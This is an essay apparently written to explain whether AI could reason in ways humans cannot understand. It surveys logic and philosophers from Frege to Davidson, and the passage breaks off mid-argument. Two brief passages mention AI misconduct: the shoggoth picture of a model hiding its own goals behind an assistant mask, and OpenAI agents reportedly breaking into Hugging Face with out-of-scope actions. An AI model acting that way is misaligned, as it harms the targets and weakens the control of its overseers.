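# Could an AI reason in ways humans cannot understand, and how would we know?

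## What it means to say a machine reasons in a non-human way

"Non-human reasoning" means machine reasoning that differs from human reasoning, though speakers often don't specify how. The phrase comes up most often in connection with superintelligence, an imagined system that far exceeds the best human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers hold that such a system could think by principles that human logic and explanation do not reach. Others reply that if no one could make sense of a thing, no one would have grounds for calling it intelligent. The people who build AI systems now use similar language. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes current AI as something its makers grow more than design, and whose overall workings they cannot fully describe.

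Both sides use "logic", "reason" and "understand" loosely. Defining those words precisely resolves some of the disagreement and makes the rest easier to test.

### Inference, validity and three laws

An inference is a step from some statements, the premises, to another statement, the conclusion. It is valid if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false. A valid inference can have a false premise, as in "all whales are fish, all fish have gills, so all whales have gills." People can also recognize a valid inference without knowing what all its words mean, as in "every glorp is fragile, this is a glorp, so this is fragile."

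Classical logic is the standard set of rules for valid inference. Three of its principles matter most for claims about machines.

- Non-contradiction: a statement and its denial are never both true at the same time and in the same sense. The chemist's on the corner cannot be both open and not open at noon today.
- Excluded middle: either a statement or its denial is true. Either there is milk in the fridge or there isn't, even if nobody has looked.
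- Modus ponens: from "if A, then B" together with A, one may infer B. If it is Sunday, the library is shut; it is Sunday; so the library is shut.

In classical logic, anything also follows from a contradiction, which surprises most people. Suppose a shop is both open and not open. Since it is open, "the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But the shop is not open, so the other half must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. Many logicians dislike this result, and some have built paraconsistent logics, in which the last step fails. Others work in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume excluded middle. People invented and teach these systems, so breaking a classical rule would not by itself put a machine's reasoning outside human logic.

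Most everyday reasoning isn't deductive. A doctor who infers measles from a rash and a fever has evidence that makes the diagnosis likely but doesn't guarantee it. "Human logic" can therefore mean classical logic, all good human reasoning, including weighing evidence, or the way people actually reason, mistakes included. A machine can depart from human habits without having its own logic, as a pocket calculator does when it adds a long list of numbers without the mistakes people tend to make.

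### Intelligible to whom

A piece of reasoning is intelligible to a person if that person, with stated aids and a stated amount of time, can grasp why each step or conclusion follows. A claim about intelligibility therefore needs to specify the reasoning, the person, the aids and the time. For example, a specialist may be able to understand a proof in number theory with a library and a month, but not in an hour without books. The claim "Nobody can understand how the system thinks" specifies only one of the four, and there is little to check until someone supplies the other three.

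An invented case in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) shows why the reasoning itself also needs specifying. A bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a program, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network made of simple arithmetical units, arranged in ten layers of 128, with about 150,000 weighted connections between them. The bank lets Lucie watch her data, a list of roughly 100,000 integers, pass through the layers until the network outputs 550. She points to one number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank cannot answer, and tells her that the sequence of operations is too long for anyone to follow and that even someone who could hold all the numbers in their head might gain no insight.

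The length of the calculation is a different obstacle from not knowing the grounds for the score. Suppose the calculation takes ten million operations at ten seconds each. One person working without sleep would need more than three years, but a thousand clerks would finish in a little over a day. The clerks could then vouch for every multiplication, but they could not yet tell Lucie whether the program had marked her down for late card payments in her twenties or for following fans of French film on Twitter.

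Reasoning is beyond people in practice if its length, its speed or the effort it takes keeps them from following it. It is beyond them in principle if they could not follow it even with unlimited time and any aid. Lucie's arithmetic is beyond her only in practice. The bank's failure to explain the grounds shows that it has no explanation today, but doesn't show that none is possible.

Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, complicate this because their reasoning can be in two places. A model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and puts the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers first train the model to predict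 how existing documents continue. This takes more than memory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the algorithm for multiplication. Further training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce for their own use before answering. A person can read the chain of thought, but the activations look like Lucie's 13,483. Pachocki attributes much of the models' capability to this written reasoning, but he also reports that newer models are getting much smarter without writing anything out. A claim about a model's "reasoning" should therefore specify whether it concerns the text, the activations or both.

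### Six things the claim can mean

"The machine reasons in a non-human way" can mean at least six things, and different evidence bears on each. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reading | Example | What to expect if it is true | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected result | A chess program gives up its queen for no visible gain and wins twenty moves later. | Experts do not see the move coming, but follow the idea once someone plays out the continuation. | Experts had predicted the move or published the idea. |
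| Scale | A program settles a timetabling question by going through four billion cases. | People can check any single step, and can check more of them with more time, helpers or software. | The program turns out to have taken a short route that a person can work through in an afternoon. |
| Unfamiliar method | A route planner finds the shortest way across town by simulating water spreading through the streets. | The steps inside the program differ from the ones people use, yet ordinary words describe them and a person can learn them. | Inspection of the program turns up the textbook procedure. |
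| Alien concepts | A diagnostic system sorts patients by a distinction that matches no medical term or combination of terms. | The distinction stays stable and drives the output, while every human description of it fails on new patients. | A description in existing terms predicts the sorting of new patients. |
| Different logic | A system accepts "if A, then B", accepts A, and steadily rejects B. | The rejections form a pattern across subjects, survive rewording, and serve the system well. | The rejections stop once the wording is clear, or classical rules plus an unstated premise account for them. |
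| No reasoning | A program passes an exam by looking up stored answers. | Performance collapses when someone changes a question in a way that matters. | On fresh problems, a change to one premise changes the conclusion as it should. |

Whether a result is unexpected depends as much on the audience as on the machine, and the surprise wears off. Once chess players have studied a program's queen sacrifice, the next one doesn't surprise them, even though the program hasn't changed.

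A machine's reasoning can differ from a person's in scale, by using far more of the steps a person would take, or in method, by using steps a person would not have taken but can take once shown. These differences are easy to confuse. Results alone rarely show which one is present, because two programs can produce the same answer through quite different calculations, so a claim about method needs evidence from inside the program.

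An alien concept is a distinction that a system represents and uses but that has no adequate counterpart among human concepts. A system that had one would also have an unfamiliar method, since no person sorts cases that way. But an unfamiliar method doesn't require alien concepts. Simulating water is an odd way to plan a route, for example, yet every idea in it is familiar. Alien concepts don't require a different logic either. If we replace "glorp" with the diagnostic system's private distinction, the inference about glorps is still valid. People could therefore follow the form of an argument without understanding what it was about.

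Philosophers discuss the claim of a different logic using the "logical alien", an imagined thinker whose laws of inference conflict with ours. This kind of difference is the hardest to observe. To record that a system "accepts" a conditional and "rejects" its consequence, someone must first decide what its outputs mean, and a system that used "if" in an unusual sense could produce the same record. In the weaker version of the claim, a system might follow non-classical rules that people have already written down. In the stronger version, it might follow rules that no person could set out, and only then would its logic be beyond human understanding.

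The "no reasoning" account competes with the other five. A system may be effective, opaque and strange without inferring anything, just as a river reaches the sea without inference. If this account is right about a machine, the machine does not reason at all, so it would be wrong to say that it reasons in a non-human way.

### Where the published senses of "alien" fall

Much of the recent writing calls machine minds "alien", a word that covers several of these claims. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., September 2026) distinguishes three existing uses of the word, concerning capability, goals and ideas, and then proposes a stronger one.

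Their example for capability is Pachocki, who argues that machine intelligence cannot be placed on the same scale as human intelligence. A system becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough respects, even if it remains behind in others. If he is right, we should expect surprising results and reasoning on an unmanageable scale, but his argument does not establish whether a machine's concepts or rules of inference would differ from ours.

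On goals, Pierucci and colleagues draw on Marks and colleagues, who discuss the picture of the language model as a "shoggoth", a tentacled creature wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the model has its own goals and only plays the part of the helpful assistant, and its psychology may be "alien or inscrutable". Marks and colleagues do not endorse this picture. They place it at one end of a range, with the view that the model is a neutral simulation engine without goals at the other, and they leave open where the truth lies. Strange goals are not among the six readings, because a system that wanted only paperclips could still plan its factories by modus ponens. Pierucci and colleagues accordingly treat divergent goals as something people can still describe. That description suits the paperclip example but fits less well with "inscrutable", since a goal that no one could state would seem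 to involve an alien concept.

The use concerning ideas comes from Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, and it is unusual in that it comes with a measurement. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks and scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three. One score, coherence, estimates how plausibly the three blocks would occur together in a single paper. The other, availability, estimates how close the combination lies to what existing groups of authors have worked on. They then ranked the combinations by

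F = (1 − β) · z_C + β · z_U

where z_C is a combination's coherence and z_U its unavailability, each relative to the rest of the pool. They set β at 0.7, which tilts the ranking towards ideas that nobody is well placed to have. Artiles and colleagues stress that availability is relational: an idea is available to someone. Intelligibility has the same structure, but it concerns who could follow an idea, and availability concerns who would come up with it.

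"Alien" ideas in this sense are well within human reach. When the team built its scores only from work before 2025 and gave weight to unavailability, the ranking identified strictly new combinations that appeared in 2025 papers at 3.24 times the rate of chance. Authors reached those ideas within a year, so the ideas belong under unexpected results.

Pierucci and colleagues add the claim about concepts. They write M for the distinctions that a given model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains what they call xeno-representations, the alien concepts of the table. One of their illustrations, all of which are hypothetical, is a feature inside a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that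 changes what a computer program returns. A person would say that all of these overturn an expectation, but that description might only roughly match what the feature tracks. Researchers could know where such a feature sits and what happens when they alter it, and still be unable to say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues offer a programme for finding real cases and a counting argument that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions, but they grant that whether any trained model has xeno-representations has to be settled by experiment.

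How strong their claim is depends on the word "adequate", which they do not use quite consistently. They rule out mermaids and centaurs because a new combination of familiar ideas is still a familiar kind of idea. Yet their list of possible xeno-representations includes the "echoid", which makes distant positions in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling, and which they say people could describe completely. By the mermaid test, it should not be on the list. They also hope that some xeno-representations will eventually become understandable. There seem to be two claims here. The weaker claim is that a model has a concept that people do not have yet, which was also true of every scientific idea before someone introduced it. The stronger claim is that people could not acquire the concept whatever time and aids they had. An experiment in which today's descriptions all fail supports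 the weaker claim but does not settle the stronger one.

### What a state means and what makes it mean that

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, distinguish foreign content from a foreign way of acquiring content. Content is what a word or an internal state means, and metasemantics is the study of what gives it that meaning. Philosophers of language have proposed that human speech gets its meaning from the speaker's intentions, the conventions of a community, or the causal history that links a name to its bearer.

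Their example of foreign content is a data-mining system that looks for the cause of falling lifespans in a community. It has medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and more, and it picks out one factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. Perhaps no expression in any human language, simple or compound, matches that factor. This is a fairly mild case of the alien-concepts reading, because the system is still sorting things into a category, so people can ask what falls under it and perhaps learn it from examples.

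Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps contain nothing like a subject, a predicate or an "and". More generally, they allow for contents that can't be true or false. The definition of validity rests on truth, so it would be hard to apply to such contents. One could call the transitions between states with these contents a different logic, or decline to call them inferences, and the definitions given so far are compatible with either choice.

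Foreign metasemantics, in which an unfamiliar mechanism gives words their meaning, is separate from foreign content. A language model's sentence "snow is white" might get its meaning from something nothing like a speaker's intention. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as one possibility, the way Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplied training text for GPT-3, extracts and stores what it finds. The sentence could still mean that snow is white. Cappelen and Dever note that the two issues are independent, since familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms can each produce either familiar or foreign content. Learning words from scraped text and not from growing up among people, as language models are often said to do, is therefore not by itself evidence of alien concepts or a different logic.

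Anyone who answers "this isn't reasoning" with "it is, but of a kind you wouldn't recognise" also needs to explain why it counts as reasoning at all. The same applies to claims about meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that their pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When challenged, the owner replies that rocks do not come to mean things as people do, and that a rock's meaning comes from the position of its quartz crystals. The reply is unconvincing because nothing about quartz crystals explains how a rock could mean anything.

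Cappelen and Dever conclude that the systems they considered are "fundamentally different, but not alien". People built those systems to draw distinctions that people care about, such as between malignant and benign tumours. This is a reason to expect the systems to share much of their content with humans, but it doesn't rule out content that humans don't share.

### Weak evidence for a strong claim

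The most common mistake in arguments about machine reasoning is to use evidence for one of the weaker readings to support a stronger one. In a hypothetical example, a container port lets a program assign ships to berths. One night the program keeps three berths empty for six hours while ships wait outside, and the dispatchers assume there is a fault. By morning, the total waiting time is a fifth below normal, and the supplier announces that its system reasons in a way humans cannot understand.

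So far the port has evidence of an unexpected result. An engineer then opens the log and finds that the program compared forty million schedules, which is evidence of the scale of its search. She also finds that a large tanker was due on a late tide and that ships leaving those three berths would have blocked its channel. Given the tide tables and the sailing times, the dispatchers can work out by ordinary inference that it was better to wait. None of this supports the supplier's claim about logic, and the dispatchers' ability to work this out counts against it.

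The mistake is in how the word "nobody" is used. No dispatcher understood the empty berths during those six hours that night, without the log. The supplier's claim is true only if nobody could understand them, no matter what aids they had or how long they took.

A sceptic can make the same mistake in the other direction by concluding from the engineer's explanation that the program plans as a dispatcher does. The explanation shows why the schedule was a good one, but not how the program arrived at it. The program might have used an unfamiliar method, or even an alien concept that happened to give the right answer that night. To find out, someone would have to examine the computation.

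Anyone judging a claim that a machine reasons in a non-human way should first settle what the claim means, including who would have to understand the reasoning, with what aids and in how much time. They should then ask whether the claim makes sense on that reading and whether any formal result limits it. Only then is it clear what would count as evidence in the system's results, its internal computation, attempts to teach people what it does, and the reasoning it writes down. The last step is to decide how much that evidence supports.

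## Weighing the argument that a superintelligence would leave human logic behind

People who expect a superintelligence to leave human logic behind usually argue that logic could have been different, that human minds can't form certain concepts, that nobody can set limits in advance on posthuman minds, or that the machine will be to people as people are to dogs. Taken strictly, their conclusion is that the machine would follow rules no person could set out, which is the stronger version of the different-logic reading. Only the first argument is directly about rules of inference. The others, if sound, mostly support the claim about alien concepts.

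### Could logic have been different?

René Descartes held that everything other than God depends on God's will, including the truths of mathematics and logic, so God could have willed different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Modal Metaphysics* quotes his letters on this. In 1630 he told Marin Mersenne that God was free to make it untrue that all the radii of a circle are equal. In 1644 he told Mesland that God could have made contradictory statements true together, but added that people should not try to comprehend this, because their nature is incapable of it.

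Even if Descartes was right, the laws of logic God laid down would still apply to all of creation, including computers. His doctrine is about what could have been true, so it doesn't support a claim about how a superintelligence could reason in the world as it is.

Two modern readings of Descartes would help the argument more, because they locate necessity in the human mind. Harry Frankfurt takes him to mean that the eternal truths are as contingent as any others and seem necessary only because of how our rational faculties work. Jonathan Bennett likewise takes possibility and necessity to reflect how our minds are built. A mind built differently might then find different things necessary. The objection is that if our clearest reasoning shows only how things appear to us, Descartes could not claim to know his starting premise, that God can do anything, since he reached it by the same reasoning.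 Lilli Alanen avoids this problem by reading him as saying that the eternal truths are fully necessary and that people simply don't understand how a free act of God produced them. This makes Descartes more consistent, but it doesn't support the idea of an alien reasoner, because two and two then make four for everyone.

Benno Erdmann, a German philosopher writing in the 1890s, made the argument without needing God as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) reconstructs it roughly as follows:

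1. People cannot conceive of an alternative to the basic laws of logic.
2. The limits of what people can conceive are limits of the human mind.
3. So the laws of logic hold relative to human thinking, and other minds might have different ones.

Erdmann said that logical laws have only "hypothetical necessity", meaning they are necessary for minds like ours. In 1907 he gave further reasons for this view: we know how we think only from experience, and the human species will not last forever. Human thought also developed out of simpler forms, so it might develop further, to a complexity that calls for different norms. This last point resembles what people now say about superintelligence. But Erdmann immediately added that "we have no reason to expect such further development", because he was concerned with possibility, not probability. Using his argument to predict what machines will do requires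 an extra premise, which he did not supply.

Gottlob Frege answered that Erdmann had confused being true with being taken to be true. Edmund Husserl objected instead that the argument is unstable. We can always imagine alternatives to a psychological law, for instance that people remember smells better than faces. If the laws of logic were psychological laws, we could imagine alternatives to them too, and the first premise would be false. Jack Meiland, who defended Erdmann on other points in 1976, saw a related difficulty. If our logic limits what we can think, it is hard to see how Erdmann could have come to believe that a different logic was possible.

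Remmel Nunn gave the best reply in 1978. He imagined a computer whose design makes it commit a certain formal mistake every time. The computer can't detect the mistake, because the faulty rule is one of the rules it uses to check for errors. People might be in the same position. We couldn't state a different logic, but we could understand by analogy how there might be one.

This answers Meiland, but it supports a different conclusion from Erdmann's. Suppose the computer reasons: "If it has rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it has rained." We call this a mistake because it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, for example when the street is wet only because someone has just washed it. If people are in the computer's position, one of our own rules sometimes does the same, and a superintelligence could detect it. It would then have found an error in human logic by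 a standard that applies to both it and us, but Erdmann's argument requires that there be no such standard.

A relativist can reject a shared standard of truth and speak only of what is true for a species. Meiland pointed out in 1977 that one judgement could then be true for humans and false for machines without contradiction. Wilhelm Jerusalem, defending this kind of relativism in 1905, argued that two species with entirely different constitutions would share no judgements. But then they would have nothing to disagree about, and the machine would have concepts alien to us rather than laws of logic that conflict with ours.

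The evolutionary version replaces God's will with natural selection. Selection shaped how people reason, and it favors traits that help them survive and reproduce, whether or not their beliefs are true. Our logic might therefore be a collection of habits that suited our ancestors, and a machine with a different history need not share it.

This is plausible as an account of human habits, but much less plausible as an account of validity. Husserl argued against the psychologists of his day that if the laws of the syllogism described how people think, nobody would ever commit a fallacy, yet people often reason badly. An argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, and that doesn't depend on what happened to our ancestors. The contrast between truth and survival is also too sharp, because valid reasoning can help an animal survive. Suppose a monkey knows that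 a leopard is in one of two trees and sees that it isn't in the first. If the monkey concludes that the second tree is safe, it will probably leave fewer offspring than monkeys that reason correctly.

A defender can fairly reply that natural selection tested our reasoning on problems like avoiding leopards and finding fruit, and that success with those doesn't guarantee that it works for, say, infinite collections. Mathematicians have disagreed about infinite collections, and intuitionists give up the law of excluded middle partly because of them. But people had that disagreement with each other and wrote down both sets of rules, so it illustrates only the weaker version of the different-logic reading. The premise about a different history is also doubtful for current language models, which learn largely from human writing.

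### Does being unable to form a concept affect logic?

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to make progress on, and mysteries, which lie beyond human abilities. He argued from biology that a child learns a language quickly from scattered examples because her mind is already organised for that task, and that a mind organised for some tasks will be badly suited to others. The ability to form scientific theories presumably has limits too. Chomsky gave the example of a rat in a maze, which can learn to turn right at every second fork. No amount of training will teach it the rule of turning right at prime-numbered forks (the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh).

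Colin McGinn gave this idea a definition in 1989. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. He applied the definition to consciousness, which he held is explained by some natural property of the brain. People can look for this property only through introspection, which acquaints them with experience but not the brain, or through perception, which acquaints them with the brain but not experience. Since neither reveals the link between the two, he concluded that people cannot find the explanatory property. He thought a different type of mind might understand it easily.

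Applying this to machines requires the further assumption that a superintelligence might form concepts in ways that people can't. If so, it could have alien concepts that people could not understand even in principle. That conclusion is stronger than anything researchers have shown about an existing system.

McGinn tries to show that a true theory is inaccessible to people in principle. The main objection, from Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), is that this doesn't follow from people's inability to grasp the theory intuitively. Many physicists, for example, say they can't picture what quantum mechanics describes, but they can write it down, teach it and use it to predict experimental results. Diana Pérez identifies another weakness in McGinn's case, which is that it rests partly on a modular conception of the mind, roughly the idea that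 the mind consists of separate faculties with their own domains. If people can combine those faculties, or work around them with mathematics and instruments, the limits of each faculty don't determine what people can understand.

McGinn's defenders can give up his examples and still argue that it would be surprising if a brain that evolved on the savannah could form every concept there is. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to rule out alien concepts. But it doesn't help us judge whether a particular machine has such concepts, because it includes no example of a concept that people lack and no way to tell a permanent limit from an idea nobody has had yet.

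Even a successful argument for closure would not show that a superintelligence would leave human logic behind, because an inference can use unfamiliar concepts and still follow familiar logic, as the one about glorps does. McGinn's definition of closure covers properties and theories, but not rules of inference. Chomsky's mysteries are unanswered questions, and a machine might answer one by applying modus ponens to ideas we don't have.

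One could try to close the gap by supposing that the missing concept is itself a logical one, like "if" or "not". For example, the inference "Most of the jurors are women, and most of the jurors are over fifty, so at least one juror is a woman over fifty" is valid, but logicians have shown that "most" cannot be defined using only "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "is the same as". Somebody who had only those words could not state the rule behind the inference. If she learned "most", she could make new inferences without giving up any old ones. A machine with a logical concept we lacked might likewise go beyond our logic without contradicting it.

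New concepts sometimes create problems for existing rules of logic. Once a language has a word for "true" that applies to its own sentences, someone can say "this sentence is not true", and the usual classical rules then lead to a contradiction. Some logicians have responded by changing the rules. So a limit on the concepts we can form could matter to logic indirectly, if a concept beyond that limit also caused problems for classical rules. An argument for this would have to show that such a concept exists, which neither Chomsky nor McGinn tries to do.

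### Posthuman minds

*Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) describes the British philosopher Nick Land's prediction that capitalism, which keeps revolutionising its own means of production, will end in an artificial superintelligence that completely exceeds human comprehension. Land expects thinking to advance through "a becoming inhuman of cognition", not through people thinking more deeply, and he holds that human concepts of reason will not apply to what follows. Le compares the superintelligence's arrival to a wall across the future that people can't see over.

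If Land is right, some future reasoning is beyond people in principle, but his prediction doesn't specify whether the obstacle would be the size of the calculations, the concepts or the logic. The comparison with a wall makes this problem worse, because if nobody can see over the wall, nobody can report that classical logic fails on the other side. *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) similarly argues that Land's proposal fails because he doesn't commit himself to any specified ground or programme. Reza Negarestani, whose early work Land influenced, objects that people who talk this way never explain what makes such a mind intelligent.

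Le thinks that Land has convincing answers to Negarestani. The most defensible form of Land's view may be the modest claim that current human standards of good thinking are not final, and that no one should expect a more capable thinker to stop at them. People have changed their standards before, such as when they accepted negative numbers and, later, geometries in which parallel lines behave in unfamiliar ways. But they could explain why they had changed their minds, and the modest claim gives no reason to expect that nobody will be able to explain the next change.

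The media theorist Luciana Parisi makes a more specific claim about computation in general. According to *The philosophical disability of reason*, she holds that the results of a modern computation are "not contained in the logical premises of the system" because the computation produces more than anyone put into it. The article criticizes her view, arguing that the extra output is data the program had not yet used. Treating this as a break with logic is also problematic because the conclusions of most everyday reasoning, such as a doctor's diagnosis, aren't contained in their premises either.

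David Roden gives the most careful argument of this group in *Posthuman Life* (2014). By "posthuman" he means a descendant of human beings or their technology that can act outside the network of human institutions and purposes, having gained that ability. Other philosophers have argued for limits on what posthumans could be like, for example that any agent must be interpretable by others or must experience time somewhat as we do. Roden replies that they draw these limits from reflection on human experience and practice. He calls some of our experience "dark" because having it gives us little or no understanding of what it is. Reflection is therefore an unreliable guide to our own minds and a worse one to minds that don't exist yet. He concludes that we can find out what posthumans are like only by meeting or making them.

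If this argument is sound, it removes a reason for ruling out some of the six readings, but it doesn't establish any of them. The easiest mistake to make with it is to go from "we know of no limit" to "there is no limit". Not knowing of a limit means we can't rule out a posthuman mind that reasons by unknown laws, but it gives us no evidence for one. The same is true of a posthuman mind that uses modus ponens as people do. Roden could accept this, since his claim is about what people can know in advance. His argument is more useful for challenging someone who is certain that a machine could never have a different logic than for supporting someone who is certain that one will.

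### People, dogs and machines

The comparison with dogs is usually about understanding. According to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who disagrees with McGinn, McGinn's allies argue that a dog will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, so there are bound to be things that people will never understand, and that it is arrogant to deny this. The version about superintelligence adds that the gap between the machine and people will be at least as wide as the gap between people and dogs.

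Dogs lack the concept of a prime number and can't follow a long chain of steps, so the comparison with dogs supports the idea that a superintelligence could have concepts we lack and reason on a larger scale. It doesn't support the idea that a superintelligence would have a different logic, because our logic doesn't conflict with that of dogs. In an old story about the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog came to a meeting of three paths, sniffed two without finding the scent, and ran down the third without sniffing it. Chrysippus thought the dog had inferred that the quarry took the third path because it had taken one of the three and neither of the first two. The dog may have been following a simpler habit, but if dogs reason at all, they seem to do so in ways we can recognise and approve. If the comparison holds, a superintelligence should be able to recognise our valid inferences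 and make many more.

The comparison also depends on placing dogs, people and machines on one scale. Pachocki denies that people and machines share one, even though he worries about how capable machines are becoming. A system that is far ahead of people at mathematics but behind them at something else doesn't compare to people the way people compare to dogs.

Language also lets people investigate concepts that are new to them. Suppose a machine tells a mathematician that it sorts networks by a property she has never heard of. She can ask for ten examples and for a case that only just fails. She can name the property, write down a guess about it, test the guess on new cases, and leave her notes to a student who continues the work after she retires. A dog can do none of this with prime numbers, however long it has, because it can't even consider the question.

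Language lets people learn new distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers have to choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue, where English speakers can just say "blue". They note that having a word for a distinction is separate from having the distinction itself, and an English speaker can learn the Russian usage from a paint chart. Writing extends this by letting people keep intermediate results that no one could hold in their head and divide the work among many readers. People have done their hardest thinking with records and with each other for thousands of years, which the comparison with dogs leaves out by treating people as single, unaided animals.

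This weakens the comparison a good deal but doesn't refute it. Writing something down doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it, as Lucie's columns of numbers showed. The best reply in defense of the comparison is that language may be one threshold among several. A dog can't imagine what it is missing, so our inability to think of a further threshold is weak evidence that there isn't one. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can already understand anything that has an explanation, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI will make some decisions that can't be explained in any way people could follow. The comparison with dogs doesn't settle this disagreement, because dogs lack language and the disagreement is about minds that have it.

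### What AI researchers mean by "alien"

Pachocki's September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, is mainly about where machine intelligence comes from and how hard it is to control, although people who believe that machines will outgrow human logic can point to its title. Pachocki writes that because AI results from a fundamentally different process, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". By "principles" he means values, and he goes on to discuss honesty, integrity and love for humanity, though out of context the word could be taken to mean the laws of logic.

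His main worry is generalisation, meaning how a system applies what it learned in training to situations it did not meet there. His example is the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of their training. A person who understood the point of that boundary would probably have seen that it ruled out the other actions too. This is a serious difference in how a system extends a principle, but it could arise without any invalid inference, because an agent that reasoned perfectly from too narrow a rule would act the same way.

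Pachocki compares the study of these systems with neuroscience, since in both fields researchers can find small mechanisms but can't describe the whole. The comparison helps because nobody concludes from the lack of a full description of the brain that humans follow a logic they can't understand. The lack of a description leaves all six readings open, including the one in which the machine's methods are ordinary.

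The researchers who use the word for goals, ideas or concepts make no claim about logic either.

OpenAI published a second post alongside Pachocki's essay, on how much AI research its agents now do. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So OpenAI's staff can evaluate and correct at least some of the work of systems that their chief scientist calls alien. This is evidence about the results and management of the work, and doesn't establish that anyone understands the computation that produced it.

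## Weighing the reply that a mind no one could understand would not be reasoning

People who claim that a superintelligence would reason by laws no person could follow are still calling what it does reasoning, and many philosophers would reply that this is unjustified. Reasoning involves premises, conclusions and the possibility of getting something wrong. If nobody could find any of these in what the machine does, nobody would have grounds for calling it reasoning rather than just a very complicated physical process, like the weather.

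The reply has several versions, and they don't all establish the same thing. Frege's version is about what a law of logic is, Davidson's is about how anyone comes to understand a speaker, and Negarestani's is about the word "intelligence". James Conant, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, doubts that we have managed to imagine a logical alien.

### Frege's new kind of madness

In the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege imagined people discovering beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. A logician like Erdmann, for whom logical laws describe the human mind, could only note that one set of laws held for those beings and another for us. Frege said he would call the beings' thinking a new kind of madness.

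Frege could call it madness because he thought the laws of logic set a standard. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, explains that Frege distinguished laws that state what is the case from laws that prescribe what ought to be. The laws of physics state how bodies move, so they also prescribe how to think about bodies if one wants to think truly. Frege held that the laws of logic likewise do both. They state truths that hold for every subject, so they prescribe how one ought to think about anything. Beings who broke these laws would not have laws of their own as a result, just as a driver who does fifty in a thirty zone hasn't shown that a different limit applies to him. We could still ask whether they or we were right. Frege allowed that we can suppose such beings exist, but he denied that we can suppose they are right.

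The word "madness" suggests that the beings still have thoughts, since a mad person does. But Conant also finds in Frege the view, inherited from Immanuel Kant, that illogical thought is not thought at all. On this view, anyone who understands a thought faces the question of whether to accept it as true or reject it as false. Words that raise no such question express only a mock thought, which is no more a kind of thought than stage thunder is a kind of thunder. So if the beings tell us that the river is frozen and also that it isn't, Frege could say either that they believe something false or that they haven't yet told us anything about the river.

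On Frege's view, no machine could reason well by laws that conflict with the true laws of logic. If beings who appear to follow such laws believe something false, a machine with laws like theirs would be reasoning badly. If those beings have told us nothing, the machine would not be reasoning.

But Frege doesn't show that people have found all the true laws of logic. Pearson (2011), in *Logic and Intelligibility*, reads him as writing down principles already implicit in the way people prove things. Peter Sullivan objects that validity would then amount to agreement with human practice. Pearson answers that, for Frege, the principles are implicit in our practice because they are valid. This answer avoids a kind of relativism, but it doesn't guarantee that human practice contains every valid principle. A machine that used valid principles we had missed would still be sane by Frege's standard.

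Pearson contrasts Frege with W. V. Quine, who gave similar advice without treating logic as special. Quine thought that if a translation has foreigners affirming simple contradictions, the translation is probably wrong, just as it would be if it had them routinely calling red things "blue". Calling such a translation very unlikely is a weaker objection than Frege's and easier to defend.

### Davidson on finding a believer

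In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues against the doctrine that different people, cultures or periods organise experience with systems of concepts that can't be translated into one another. He treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that translate into each other. The question of whether there could be a completely alien scheme then becomes whether there could be a language that we couldn't translate any significant part of.

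There is a very short argument that there couldn't be. Any evidence that we can't interpret some activity, it goes, is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. Popular versions of the reply often stop here. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but that the short argument merely decrees it, by making translation into a familiar language part of the definition of a language. His own argument is longer, and runs roughly as follows:

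1. To treat sounds as speech, we have to treat the speaker as having many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that the ice is thin presents herself as believing it, and intends to.
2. We can't work out what her words mean without knowing a good deal about what she believes, and we can't draw fine distinctions among her beliefs without understanding her words.
3. We can start by noticing which sentences she holds true, but her holding a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes.
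4. The only way in is to assume that she is right about most things, and to match her sentences with the circumstances in which, by our own lights, they are true.
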